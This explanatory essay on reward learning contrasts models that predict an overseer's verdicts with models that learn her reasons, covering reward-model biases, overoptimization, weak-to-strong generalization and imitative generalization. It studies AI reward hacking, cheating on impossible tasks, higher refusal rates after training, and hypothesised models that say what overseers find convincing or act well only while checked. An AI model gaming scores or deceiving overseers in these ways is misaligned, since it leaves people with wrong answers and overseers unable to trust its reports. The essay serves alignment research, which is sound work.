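# Learning an Overseer's Reasons versus Predicting the Overseer's Verdicts

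## Verdicts, reasons and the test that separates them

Developers train many AI systems on human evaluations. People compare or score a system's outputs, and training makes the kind of output they favoured more likely. A system can succeed at this either by learning to predict the evaluators' judgments or by learning the criteria and background beliefs that led to them. Systems that learn in these two ways may behave identically on familiar cases and differ only on cases unlike the ones people judged.

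Suppose a rater compares two answers to a user who asked how long cooked rice keeps in the refrigerator. Answer A is a little clumsy and cites a food agency's web page. Answer B reads better and cites a journal article, but the rater searches for the article and finds that it does not exist. She marks A as better. A learner could conclude that answers with journal citations lose, or it could learn her actual reason, which is that an answer must not invent its sources. Either lesson predicts her mark, and one comparison conveys at most one bit of information, as Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. But a learner that draws the first lesson will mark down an answer that cites a real article and accept one that invents an agency page.

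The woman in the example is the *overseer*, meaning the person, group or assisting system whose evaluations developers use to train a model. Her mark is a *verdict*, a bare judgment of an output, such as a preference, a score or an approval. Her *reasons* are the criteria, and the prior beliefs behind them, that led her to the verdict. One of those beliefs is that an article missing from every index almost certainly does not exist. Without it, her failed search would have given her no cause to mark B down. If she types "B's source is made up" beside her mark, she has added a *rationale*, a written statement of reasons, which may or may not name her actual reasons.

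Two judges can reach the same verdict for quite different reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a pair of answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The human critic preferred the first answer because the second contained historical inaccuracies. A model also preferred the first, but its critique called both answers factually correct and praised the first one's structure. A score based only on verdicts would count the model as correct.

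A *prior* is the plausibility that a reasoner gives each hypothesis before seeing the data. A neural network keeps no list of hypotheses, so its prior is the kinds of solution its training favours. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that data rarely constrain a model enough without such a prior. Before seeing any pairs, the overseer would have found "invented sources are bad" far more plausible than "journal citations are bad", but a network's training may not favour the same one.

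Cases are *in distribution* when they are new examples of the kind the model trained on, and *out of distribution* when they differ systematically from the training cases. For example, more kitchen questions answered by the same system are in distribution, while answers from a newer system that has started regularly inventing agency pages are out of distribution.

### From verdicts to a score

A *reward model* is a model that learns from verdicts to score outputs. The usual kind rests on the Bradley–Terry model of preference. As Lambert (2025) sets it out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, every item has a latent strength, and each observed preference is a noisy reflection of those strengths. If r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, then

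P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed verdicts as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs.

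A second model then writes answers, and the reward model scores them in place of the overseer. Reinforcement learning adjusts the second model to produce high-scoring answers more often.

The formula does not include reasons. When the overseer is a group, the single score also does not show whose reasons it reflects. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooling comparisons from many evaluators does not recover a neutral human preference; the score reflects an aggregation rule, which depends on how the developer sampled the comparisons and on the label model and loss function. So the criteria behind the group's verdicts may not be those of any one person.

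### Three targets that come apart

As long as an overseer makes no mistakes, predicting her verdicts and applying her criteria give the same answers. When she makes mistakes, what she would say can differ from what her own criteria imply, and both can differ from what is true. A developer could want a model to learn any of the three.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give formulas for the first split. They describe a piece of behaviour by the strength of each feature the overseer cares about, and give each feature a weight for how much she likes it. Her criteria, applied to the behaviour as it really is, give the value

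G = sum over features of (actual strength × weight).

But she can judge only by what she believes, so her feedback follows

G_O = sum over features of (believed strength × weight).

Both use the same weights, so the difference between them is the sum of (actual − believed) × weight. A mistake therefore has no effect if it concerns something she does not care about, but it can reverse the verdict if it concerns something she cares about a great deal.

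Suppose that, in the rice example, she gives readability a weight of 1 and an invented source a weight of −3. Answer A has a readability of 1 and no invented source, so it is worth 1. Answer B has a readability of 2 and one invented source, so it is worth −1. If the invented article B cites has a plausible title and she does not look it up, she takes B to be worth 2. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these values give a probability of 0.88 that she prefers A when she checks the source and 0.27 when she does not.

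If she never checks plausible titles, more verdicts will not help. The formula allows for noise, which averages out over many comparisons, but her mistake is systematic, so a reward model fitted to enough of her verdicts will learn that answers like B are worth 2. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, make the same point about sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with the user. Where evaluators reward agreement, "agree" is a simple rule that accounts for a lot of the feedback, so a model is more likely to learn it.

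An overseer can form a wrong belief in several ways. Lang and Forré mention that she may see only part of what happened, or may see all of it but lack the competence to judge it, as with a proof in a field she does not know. Their example of a partial view is a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Someone who knew what the evaluators believed could attribute their approval to grasping, which they wanted, rather than to hovering in front of the camera.

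Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a starker case. A camera watches a diamond, a thief may tamper with the camera, and people train a model to answer questions about the room. Training might produce a "human simulator", which answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. The people training it want a "direct translator", which answers with what a person should believe, given everything the system has inferred about the room. Both models fit the training data equally well if the people labelling it make no mistakes, but any mistake favours the human simulator, which reproduces it.

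Truth can also part from the overseer's criteria. An answer that invents its source may still have the right figure, and a real agency page may be out of date. The possibilities for the rice question are these, supposing that she prefers B's prose whenever she has no complaint about its source:

| Situation | What the overseer would say | What her criteria imply | Which answer has the right figure |
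|---|---|---|---|
| She looks for B's article and finds nothing; A's figure is right | A | A | A |
| She does not look; A's figure is right | B | A | A |
| She looks and finds nothing; B's figure is right | A | A | B |
| She does not look; B's figure is right | B | A | B |

When she does not look and B happens to have the right figure, her verdict matches the truth by luck but goes against her own criteria. A developer who wants correct answers would grade that verdict differently from one who wants answers that meet the overseer's standards. Questions of fact at least have a well-defined true answer, even when nobody can check it. For a question like which of two condolence notes is kinder, there may be no truth beyond what someone's criteria imply on careful reflection.

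Methods for learning an overseer's reasons mostly target what her criteria imply, so they inherit any faults in the criteria. They are meant to avoid her mistakes in applying the criteria, which better prediction of her verdicts cannot do. In an essay on inferring goals from behaviour, Christiano observes that a perfectly accurate model of a person leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". Doing better than the person requires an account of which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Accuracy, the usual standard for a model, doesn't help identify them, because the most accurate model reproduces the mistakes too.

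### What a fair test requires

Suppose a developer trains one model on verdicts and another on verdicts plus reasons, and the second does better. Something other than the reasons could have caused the improvement.

Both arms need the same items and the same verdicts. This is harder than it sounds, because a person who has to write down why she prefers an answer may look at it more carefully, and then the reasons arm has better verdicts before any model has read a rationale. The clean procedure is to collect verdicts and rationales together and delete the rationales for the verdict arm. (A developer with a fixed budget might instead compare one rationale with the several extra verdicts the same money would buy. That is a sensible question about cost, but the answer will not show what the reasons taught.)

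The arms also need a comparable amount of training text. A rationale adds words to every item, and those words can help a model even if it doesn't use them as reasons. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, found that small models trained on a larger model's written reasoning gained nearly as much when the reasoning came after the answer and its words were scrambled. One remedy is to give the comparison arm text that is similar in kind but wrong for the case. Harris and colleagues do this by matching descriptions of the evaluator to the correct training examples in one arm and shuffling them among the examples in another.

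Scrambling a rationale leaves in words such as "source" and "invented", which may be most of what a model needs. Shuffling rationales between items keeps them fluent but pairs them with the wrong cases, so it better tests whether the reason has to belong to the verdict. But if one criterion governs the whole dataset, a shuffled rationale also reveals that criterion, and the comparison will understate what reasons contribute.

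The control text should enter training in the same way as the rationale, because a text that a model has to learn to write affects training differently from one it can ignore. *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) distinguishes explanations that a model learns to produce, explanations that it reads as input, and explanations that serve as a prior by shaping which solutions it favours.

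A *spurious feature* is one that accompanies the preferred outputs in training but is not why the overseer preferred them. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) gives response length and stylistic bias as examples. The spurious feature still accompanies the overseer's criterion in fresh in-distribution cases, and Geirhos and colleagues stress that such cases cannot distinguish the intended rule from a shortcut. The test therefore needs cases where the feature and the criterion favor different outputs. Hwang and colleagues illustrate this with a robot arm whose owner wants a box big enough for toys. In every training comparison, the owner prefers a large red box to a small blue one. The informative test compares a large blue box with a small red one.

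The experiment in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2021) comes close to meeting all of these conditions. Agents earn a reward for picking the odd one out among several objects. During training, the right object is odd in colour, shape and texture at once. At test, one object is odd in colour, another in shape and a third in texture, so the agent's choice reveals which feature it was using. All the agents are rewarded under the same rule, but one group also learns to predict explanations that mention only colour, another only shape, and another only texture. The shape and texture groups are trained on nearly the same amount and kind of text, and differ only in the feature that their explanations name.

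Experimenters also have to decide which of the three targets defines the right answers for the test. If the same overseer labels the test items with the same blind spot, a model that copies her mistakes perfectly gets full marks, while a model that applies her criteria better than she does loses points. Experimenters can avoid this by having her check the test items with more time and better tools, or by using an artificial task in which they set the criterion themselves. The artificial task is cleaner but provides less evidence about criteria that people actually hold.

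### Where reasons can come from

A developer can search for a hypothesis that people can read and find plausible and that explains the data, or infer written criteria from a record of verdicts. A designer's flawed objective can be evidence of the objective the designer wanted. Overseers can state their reasons alongside their preferences, and a judging model can write an assessment before it gives a verdict. Overseers can also judge each step of a piece of work, which shows where a fault is and not just that there is one. A developer can also write down principles and the reasons for them, then train a model on the document.

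## What a model learns from verdicts alone

Each of those sources of reasons costs more than a bare verdict, so it matters how far a model can get on verdicts by themselves. A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a reward model scores answers on just two features:

score = w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × length.

The overseer cares only about accuracy, but in every training pair one answer is both one unit more accurate and one unit longer than the other. Its score is therefore higher by w₁ + w₂, where w₁ is the weight on accuracy and w₂ is the weight on length. If the overseer makes occasional mistakes and picks this answer 88% of the time, the score difference under the Bradley–Terry formula is about 2, and any two weights that add up to 2 fit her verdicts equally well.

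Now take a test pair that differs by (1, −1.5), meaning that the more accurate answer is 1.5 units shorter.

| Weights (accuracy, length) | Lead on a training pair | Probability of preferring the more accurate answer | Lead on the test pair | Probability of preferring the more accurate answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0.88 | 2 | 0.88 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.88 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 0.88 | −3 | 0.05 |

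Only the first set of weights gets the test pair right. More generally, if the weights add up to 2, the reward model gets the pair right exactly when w₁ is above 1.2.

A million more training pairs of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the sum of the weights but would not determine how that sum is split between them. A modest number of pairs like the test pair would determine the split. If the overseer picks the more accurate answer in 88% of those too, only (2, 0) fits both sets. But the developer would have to know to vary length, and real answers differ in many ways at once.

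### What breaks the tie

When the verdicts don't determine the split between the two weights, the split depends on where training starts. Reward models usually learn by gradient descent, which changes the weights a little at a time in whichever direction reduces the error fastest. On pairs that all differ by (1, 1), every step adds the same amount to both weights, so the difference between them never changes. Training that starts at (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), which fails the test pair, while training that starts at (1, −1) ends at (2, 0), which passes.

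The result also depends on how strongly the network represents each feature. Suppose a unit of length produces a signal inside the network three times as strong as a unit of accuracy does. Gradient descent from zero then gives length an effective weight of 1.8 and accuracy 0.2, a ratio of nine to one, because signal strength multiplies both how fast a weight grows and how much it contributes. If the strengths are reversed, the effective weights are too, and the reward model ranks the test pair correctly.

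The starting point and the prominence of features are both part of the network's prior. Neither comes from the overseer. They usually come from the language model that developers turn into the reward model, which has already learned from a vast amount of text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on identical preference data from two starting points, the open-weight language models Llama and Gemma. They then scored every item in each model's vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Words about freedom and achievement ranked higher in reward models built on Llama, while words about love and relationships ranked higher in those built on Gemma.

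In a run on about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed for roughly the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Across runs of different sizes, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma, and reward models built on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from the other two after that many. More pairs presumably helped because real preference data are more varied than the pairs in the example. Few raters will have judged anything like one-word answers, which makes them useful for testing what the base model contributes when the verdicts give little guidance.

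Length causes problems in practice. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a 2024 paper on methods that train a model on preferences without a separate reward model, reports that smaller models extrapolate more strongly from simple features such as length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. They compared each incorrect answer with a correct answer of ordinary length (about 170 words on average) and with a padded version of that correct answer (about 480 words). A reward model without length bias would pick the correct answer equally often in both cases, but none of the five did.

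An older model in the test favoured padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, sometimes chose a concise wrong answer over a long right one. In the example's terms, the developers had moved w₂ from positive to negative. Fein and colleagues could reduce the length bias afterwards by finding the direction in the network's internal activity that separates long answers from short ones and subtracting it. The same method worked for biases against hedged answers and about answer order, but it did much less for sycophancy or for a bias towards particular models' writing styles. Someone also has to think of a feature before the method can be used on it.

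### Optimizing against the score

A wrong weight does limited harm while the reward model only ranks answers like the ones it trained on. The harm grows when a developer trains another model, the *policy*, to produce answers that score well. With weights of (1, 1), a unit of padding adds as much to the score as a unit of accuracy, and padding is usually easier to produce. An answer that gives up one unit of accuracy for three units of length scores two points higher. So the policy moves toward answers that are longer but less accurate, a combination that the training pairs did not include.

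This can happen even if the policy has no understanding of the reward model's weakness. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains that just keeping the outputs with high scores can make a rare error common. Suppose one in a hundred of the policy's answers is padded nonsense that the reward model scores above everything else. If the developer draws a hundred answers and keeps the top-scoring one, it is nonsense 63% of the time. With five hundred draws, the figure is over 99%.

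*Better Call Reward* (2026) gives a small example from law, in which the score rewarded surface features of legal writing. During training, the model's answers became wordier and persistently non-committal, with more citations and jargon. On 84 held-out cases, its score rose but its correctness did not. Because the score measured the wrong thing from the start, the result shows how a model behaves when trained on a bad proxy, but not how often training on verdicts produces one.

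Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of the effect for learned reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the overseer and treated its "gold" score as correct by definition. They had it label 100,000 pairs, trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of them, optimized a policy against each proxy, and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising during optimization, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

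They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which captures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from its starting point. When a developer draws n answers and keeps the best, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for a thousand draws and 10 for sixty thousand. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for picking the best of n, and

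R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α reflects how fast the gold score improves at first, and β how fast the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. In the first formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted that formula to data from up to a thousand draws, and it correctly predicted the results for up to sixty thousand.

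The overseer in this experiment always correctly marked the answer with the higher gold score as better, so the decline came entirely from what the proxies had failed to learn. Random error probably does not explain all of it. Gao and colleagues show that if a proxy were the gold score plus well-behaved independent noise, optimization would raise the proxy score partly by selecting for noise, but the gold score would never fall. If the gold score and the noise had equal variance, for example, half of each gain in proxy score would be a gain in gold score. The gold score did fall, so either the noise was less well behaved or the proxies had systematic errors, such as a positive weight on length.

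More comparisons did help the proxies, which performed hardly better than chance with fewer than about 2,000. Above that number, training a proxy once on four times as much data improved it substantially, while training it four times on the same data made no difference. Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the starting policy as a safeguard, but it only had the same effect as stopping the policy's training early.

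Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much more comparisons help. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the attainable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

Going from ten thousand comparisons to a hundred million doubles log M, so the attainable gain rises by a factor of only about 1.4. If K is already larger than log M, moving the policy further does not help and risks overoptimization. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons.

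In the theory behind the law, the quality of each answer is independent of the quality of every other, so comparing some answers gives no information about the rest. A reward model that had learned the overseer's criterion would not face this limit, because it could apply the criterion to answers nobody had compared. Real reward models fit the curve very well, which is a little worrying, although a good fit over this range does not prove that they learned no criteria.

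### How reward models do on new cases

Other researchers have tested reward models directly on unfamiliar material. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites an experiment in which a reward model was right 72.3% of the time on familiar kinds of prompts and responses. Its accuracy fell to 70.29% when the experimenters translated the prompts into other languages, and to 65.69% when they replaced some words in the responses with random ones. The first drop is small, and the second is harder to interpret because random words can make a good answer worse, in which case a changed verdict may be correct.

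*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished prompts from real users. Leading models scored 20 or more points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. Unfamiliar prompts may account for some of the drop, but the new test also has harder tasks, and models must pick the best of four answers instead of the better of two, which cuts the score for guessing from 50% to 25%.

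Their training experiments, which used 17 reward models to train the same policy by reinforcement learning, are better evidence. When a reward model's base model or mix of training prompts differed from the policy's, the results dropped significantly, even if the reward model had a top score on the benchmark. Yet across 113 reward models, the same benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with how well a reward model picked the best of 16 answers. So a reward model that judges one policy's ordinary answers well can still work poorly for training.

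### Judgments the overseer cannot check

In the case of accuracy and length, the overseer could tell which answer was better. Suppose instead that she asks a model whether a new alloy will crack within thirty years. Nobody will know before training ends, so the reward can depend only on how convincing she finds the answer.

In the diamond example, the "human simulator" gained its advantage from the overseer's mistakes. In *Inaccessible information*, Christiano explains why training could select such a policy even if she never makes an identifiable mistake. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and this policy may be simpler than one that reports what the model knows, because it deals only with what people can verify.

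The argument depends on which policy is easier for a network to learn. Predicting what people will find convincing requires a good model of people. If the network already has a clear internal estimate of whether the alloy will crack, reporting that estimate could be easier. Christiano's remedy, imitative generalization, tries to rely on people's judgments of plausibility instead of the network's prior.

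Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a version of the question to the test by letting a small model stand in for the human overseer. They trained a weak model on correct labels, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much stronger model on those labels. Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

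(strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model).

Suppose the weak model gets 60% right, and the strong model gets 80% right when trained on correct labels and 70% when trained on the weak model's labels. The strong model has then recovered a 0.5 share of the gap between 60% and 80%. If it copied the weak model perfectly, the share would be 0.

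Strong models trained on weaker supervisors' labels nearly always outperform those supervisors. On 22 language tasks, they recovered more than 20% of the gap between the supervisor's performance and that of the same strong model trained on correct labels, even when the supervisor was very weak. The largest students often recovered over half. Larger students also copied fewer of the supervisor's errors. The models recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which ChatGPT answers people preferred, the task closest to ordinary verdict training.

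Burns and colleagues worried that their strong models might do well only because the weak model's mistakes are hard to imitate. To make imitation trivial, they added a sentence to every question that stated the weak model's answer and asked the strong model what it thought. The average share recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. An extra training term that rewards the strong model for confidence in its own answers had raised the share to about 0.8 on the original tasks, but only to 0.046 with the added sentence.

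This is an extreme test, since the strong model could copy the label from the prompt, while a model that simulates a human overseer has to work out what she would say. But a simpler experiment in the same paper supports the general point. When the wrong labels were random, the student learned to ignore them and did much better than its supervisor, but it improved on the supervisor very little when it could reproduce the supervisor's errors exactly. Burns and colleagues expect future models to be good at imitating people because they learn from text full of human behaviour, so the results with small supervisors may be too optimistic.

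More recent evidence is less direct. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. All five reward models preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same answer with it, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when only the correct answer was hedged. We would expect this if reward models learn what looks right, although the preference could have come from the base models rather than the raters. Right verdicts with wrong reasons, as in the French Revolution example, are also common. Wang and colleagues studied judging models that write a critique before giving a verdict, and found that 20–30% of correct verdicts came with a flawed critique.

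### When scores generalize well

Verdict training nevertheless works well enough that developers have relied on it for years. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score rose substantially before it fell. Malik and colleagues found that when the reward model suited the policy, reward models with benchmark scores ranging from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. The network's prior can also favour the solution the overseer wanted, in which case training on fairly few judgments may be quite effective.

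In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI chose fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model write realistic conversations that put these traits under pressure in twelve domains. They replaced 5% of the data in a normal reinforcement learning run with these conversations, and trained a baseline model on the usual data alone with the same amount of computation.

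The trained model improved on 44 of 53 evaluations that were not part of its training, and the average change across all 53 was a gain of 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. In another run, the added conversations were all about health, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, by an average of 11.3 points. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

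Some of the improvement came from refusing more often. The model trained on all the domains refused 23.9% of the requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and its refusals in everyday chat rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only the cases that both models answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, with a mean gain of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. But 7 of the 20 evaluations test the trained traits directly. On the other 13, the mean gain works out to about 0.06, and the two models scored almost the same on the tests for scheming and for deception in the model's written reasoning.

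Whether this counts as learning from verdicts alone depends on whether one considers the graders or the policy. The graders had more than bare scores to work from, because each conversation came with written criteria for the trait in question, describing what a good response should do and which failures it should avoid. The paper describes the reward as a signal for beneficial behaviour and does not explain how the criteria became a number. In ordinary reinforcement learning, though, the policy receives only the number. If that happened here, the policy generalized from bare scores, but those scores came from graders that had been given the reasons.

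A further experiment shows that the content of the criteria mattered. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations, but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of the ten evaluations they checked, while the reward for beneficial traits brought significant gains on seven. This rules out the conversations alone as the cause, but it does not compare reasons with verdicts, because the two rewards favoured different behaviour. That comparison would need a third model, trained on the same conversations with people's preferences about the same traits, without their reasons.

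## Imitative generalization: searching for a hypothesis people find plausible

*Imitative generalization* would replace the network's prior with people's sense of what is plausible. A computer searches for a written hypothesis that explains the data and people find believable. People then apply this hypothesis to new cases, and a network learns to imitate them. Christiano proposed the idea in *Learning the prior* (2020), and Beth Barnes explained a simpler version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021).

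Christiano starts with a forecasting example in which a developer has a set D of past questions with known answers and a set D* of questions about the coming years. If both sets are small, she can hire someone to study D and answer the questions in D*. If only D* is large, she can pay people to answer a random sample of it, train a network to predict their answers, and use the network to answer the rest. But if D has billions of entries, nobody can study it. Christiano's scheme replaces that study with a search, which produces a text, z, for people to read. This text could be a few pages of background assumptions and estimates.

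Each entry in D pairs an input x with a label y. The labels can be facts, as in forecasting, or an overseer's verdicts. For the question about cooked rice, x would be a pair of answers, y would be the one the overseer preferred, and z might be the sentence "an answer that invents its source is worse".

### The algorithm

The search looks for the z that maximizes

log prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z),

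where the sum runs over all the labelled pairs in D. The first term measures how plausible people find z before they see the data. The second is high when people who rely on z would give the correct labels a high probability. Asking people about every candidate would take far too long, so networks stand in for them:

1. People judge how plausible various candidates for z are, without looking at D. A network learns to predict these judgments.
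2. People take a candidate z as true, look at one input x, and judge how likely each label is. A second network learns to predict those judgments.
3. A program searches for the z with the highest score, using the two networks in place of people. As it reaches new kinds of text, people judge some of those too, and the developer retrains both networks.
4. People use the winning text, z*, to label a random sample of D*. A third network learns to predict their labels and then labels the rest.

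People only need to think about one case at a time. The second network trains only on what people would answer, not on the correct labels in D, so storing facts about the data does not improve its training performance. Those facts can improve the score only if they are in z, where people can read them.

The retraining in step 3 matters because the search optimizes against learned scores, as a policy does against a reward model. It could find a text that people would judge less plausible or useful than the networks predict.

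People are bad at putting a log probability on a page of text. Barnes suggests asking them which of two candidate hypotheses is more plausible and fitting a score to their choices, as developers do for reward models. But if everyone picks the same candidate, the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a much higher score, even if they all think it only slightly more plausible. The search will then weigh this inflated difference against the fit to the data. Christiano mentions asking for the ratio of the two probabilities, which would avoid the problem if people can estimate that ratio.

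### A husky on grass

Barnes illustrates the scheme with photographs of dogs. The people labelling them know what dogs are but can't tell the breeds apart and have no guidebook. Every husky in D is standing on snow, while some of the huskies in D* are on grass. A network trained on D could learn to recognize a husky as a large dog that looks like a wolf, or by the many white pixels in the lower half of the picture.

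Suppose D has 100 photographs and the search has narrowed to these two candidates. The numbers are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Candidate for z | Log prior | Log-likelihood on D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A husky is a picture with white pixels below" | −25 | −4 | −29 |
| "A husky is a large wolf-like dog" | −10 | −5 | −15 |

The snow rule fits slightly better. People who followed it would give the correct label a probability of about 0.96 on a typical photograph, compared with 0.95 for the other rule, because a description like "wolf-like" leaves some room for doubt that white pixels don't. A search for the best fit alone would choose snow. But people who know what a breed is would find it very strange to define one by the ground the dog stands on. A gap of 15 in the log prior means that they consider the wolf-like description about three million times as plausible, which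 easily outweighs the snow rule's better fit. Using that description, they can recognize a husky on grass.

The prior counts only once, however much data there is. With fifteen times as many photographs of the same kind, the snow rule's lead in fit would grow from 1 to 15 and the two candidates would tie. With even more, the snow rule would win. A better text might prevent this by describing the dog and adding that the huskies in this collection happen to be on snow. People could use both clues on D, and they would know to ignore the snow in photographs from elsewhere.

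### What is left for the network to generalize

A reader of *Learning the prior* asked whether the scheme only moves the problem to the last network, since that network still has a strange prior of its own. Christiano replied that this network trains on a random sample of D* and then runs on the rest of D*, so it stays within its training distribution, where neural networks do well.

If D* contains a million photographs, for example, people might label 10,000 of them for training and another 500 as a check. If the network disagrees with them on 2% of the 500, it will disagree on roughly 2% of the remainder. A developer who trained a network on D and ran it directly on D* could not make this check, because nobody could label the photographs in D* without z*. People use the text z* to generalize from D to D*, so if a new kind of photograph appears later, they have to label a new sample.

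The search itself follows Bayes' rule, by which

P(z | D) = P(D | z) × P(z) / P(D).

If the cases are independent given z, P(D | z) is the product of the terms P(y | x, z), and its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. P(D) is the same for every z, so the text with the highest score is the one people would consider most probable if they could take in all of D and update their beliefs correctly.

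A strict Bayesian would average the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities, instead of choosing one. In the husky example, averaging makes almost no difference, because a lead of 14 gives the wolf-like description odds of about 1.2 million to one. When the hypotheses are closer, the uncertainty matters, and Christiano wants z to express it. For example, if z is a text about an epidemic, it could give the average number of people each patient infects as between 2 and 3 instead of exactly 2.5.

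The prior term then becomes a penalty equal to the KL divergence between z and what people believed beforehand. If they had considered every number from 0 to 10 equally likely, narrowing the range to between 2 and 3 gives a penalty of log 10, or about 2.3. Narrowing it to between 2.4 and 2.5 gives a penalty of 4.6, so the extra precision is worthwhile only if it improves the fit by more than 2.3.

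### Why a network's own prior might be dangerous

Avoiding mislabelled huskies would be reason enough to want a better prior, but Christiano argues in a companion essay that the network's prior is also a safety problem. He considers *universal* priors, which give some weight to every pattern a computer program could produce. Formally, a prior P is universal if for every computable prior Q there is a positive constant c such that P(x) > c × Q(x) for all possible data x. Any two universal priors lead to the same predictions given enough data, but their predictions can be very different when data is limited.

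Suppose a universal prior favours short programs, but the programming language is so clumsy that every character has to appear ten times. A program that would take 1,000 characters in a good language takes 10,000 in this one. A 2,000-character interpreter for the good language, followed by the 1,000-character program, would take only 3,000. The best explanation of the data would then contain a second, better prior.

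Christiano thinks something like this could happen in a neural network. Training with a poor prior might favour a network that uses a better prior of its own to work out what to predict. He expects the simplest such networks to have goals. Many goals would give a network a reason to predict well while people are checking its predictions, and some of those goals would give it a reason to cause harm once people can no longer check them.

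He also worries that such a network might answer the questions people can check but fail on the harder ones they care about. People would then be at a disadvantage against AI systems whose goals never depend on those harder questions. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes adds that mistakes in the training data favour a network that reasons about how it is being trained, just as they favour the human simulator.

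The argument depends on an idealized prior over programs, and Christiano is unsure how serious the problem is in practice. The differences between reward models built on Llama and Gemma show that a network's prior can persist through training, but not that training selects networks with goals of their own. If Christiano is right, correcting individual biases would not be enough. He proposes starting from a prior good enough that no prior inside the network could do better.

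### A text, a library or an annotated network

A few pages of text may be enough for dog breeds, but a network trained on billions of examples learns far more than a few pages can hold. In a later interview with Filan (December 2021), Christiano describes z as a reference manual. People can divide a hard question into easier ones, but if none of them knows the height of the Eiffel Tower, dividing the question won't help them find it. They would have to look it up in the manual, which would hold what the network learned from its data.

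The manual could be as large as a library if models helped people use it. In *debate*, two copies of a model argue for different answers, and a person judges which made the better case. In *amplification*, a person answers a hard question by passing parts of it to a model; developers then train a new model to imitate the person working with the model, and repeat the process. If z were a library, two debaters could argue about what to predict for a given x, assuming everything in the library were true. Each would quote the passages that helped its case, and the judge would not have to read the rest.

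Debate would also benefit from having z. In the interview with Filan, Barnes imagines one debater who claims that a certain kind of physics problem is easier to solve by considering energy, and another who claims that considering forces is easier. Each debater's only argument is having tried a lot of problems. To decide between them, the judge would have to go back through all the training data, and do so again for every similar claim. Finding z requires searching the data only once, and the debaters can then quote the result.

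A library might also be too long to write down, so Christiano suggests that another model could produce any part of it on request. He doubts that this would work for ordinary text and prefers a structure in which each complicated idea leads to slightly simpler ones, until the ideas are simple enough for a person to read.

Barnes also considers making z a neural network with written notes on its parts, such as "this neuron responds to dogs' ears". The search would adjust the network's weights and the notes together. To label a photograph, a person would run the network, read the notes on the parts that became active, and draw her own conclusion.

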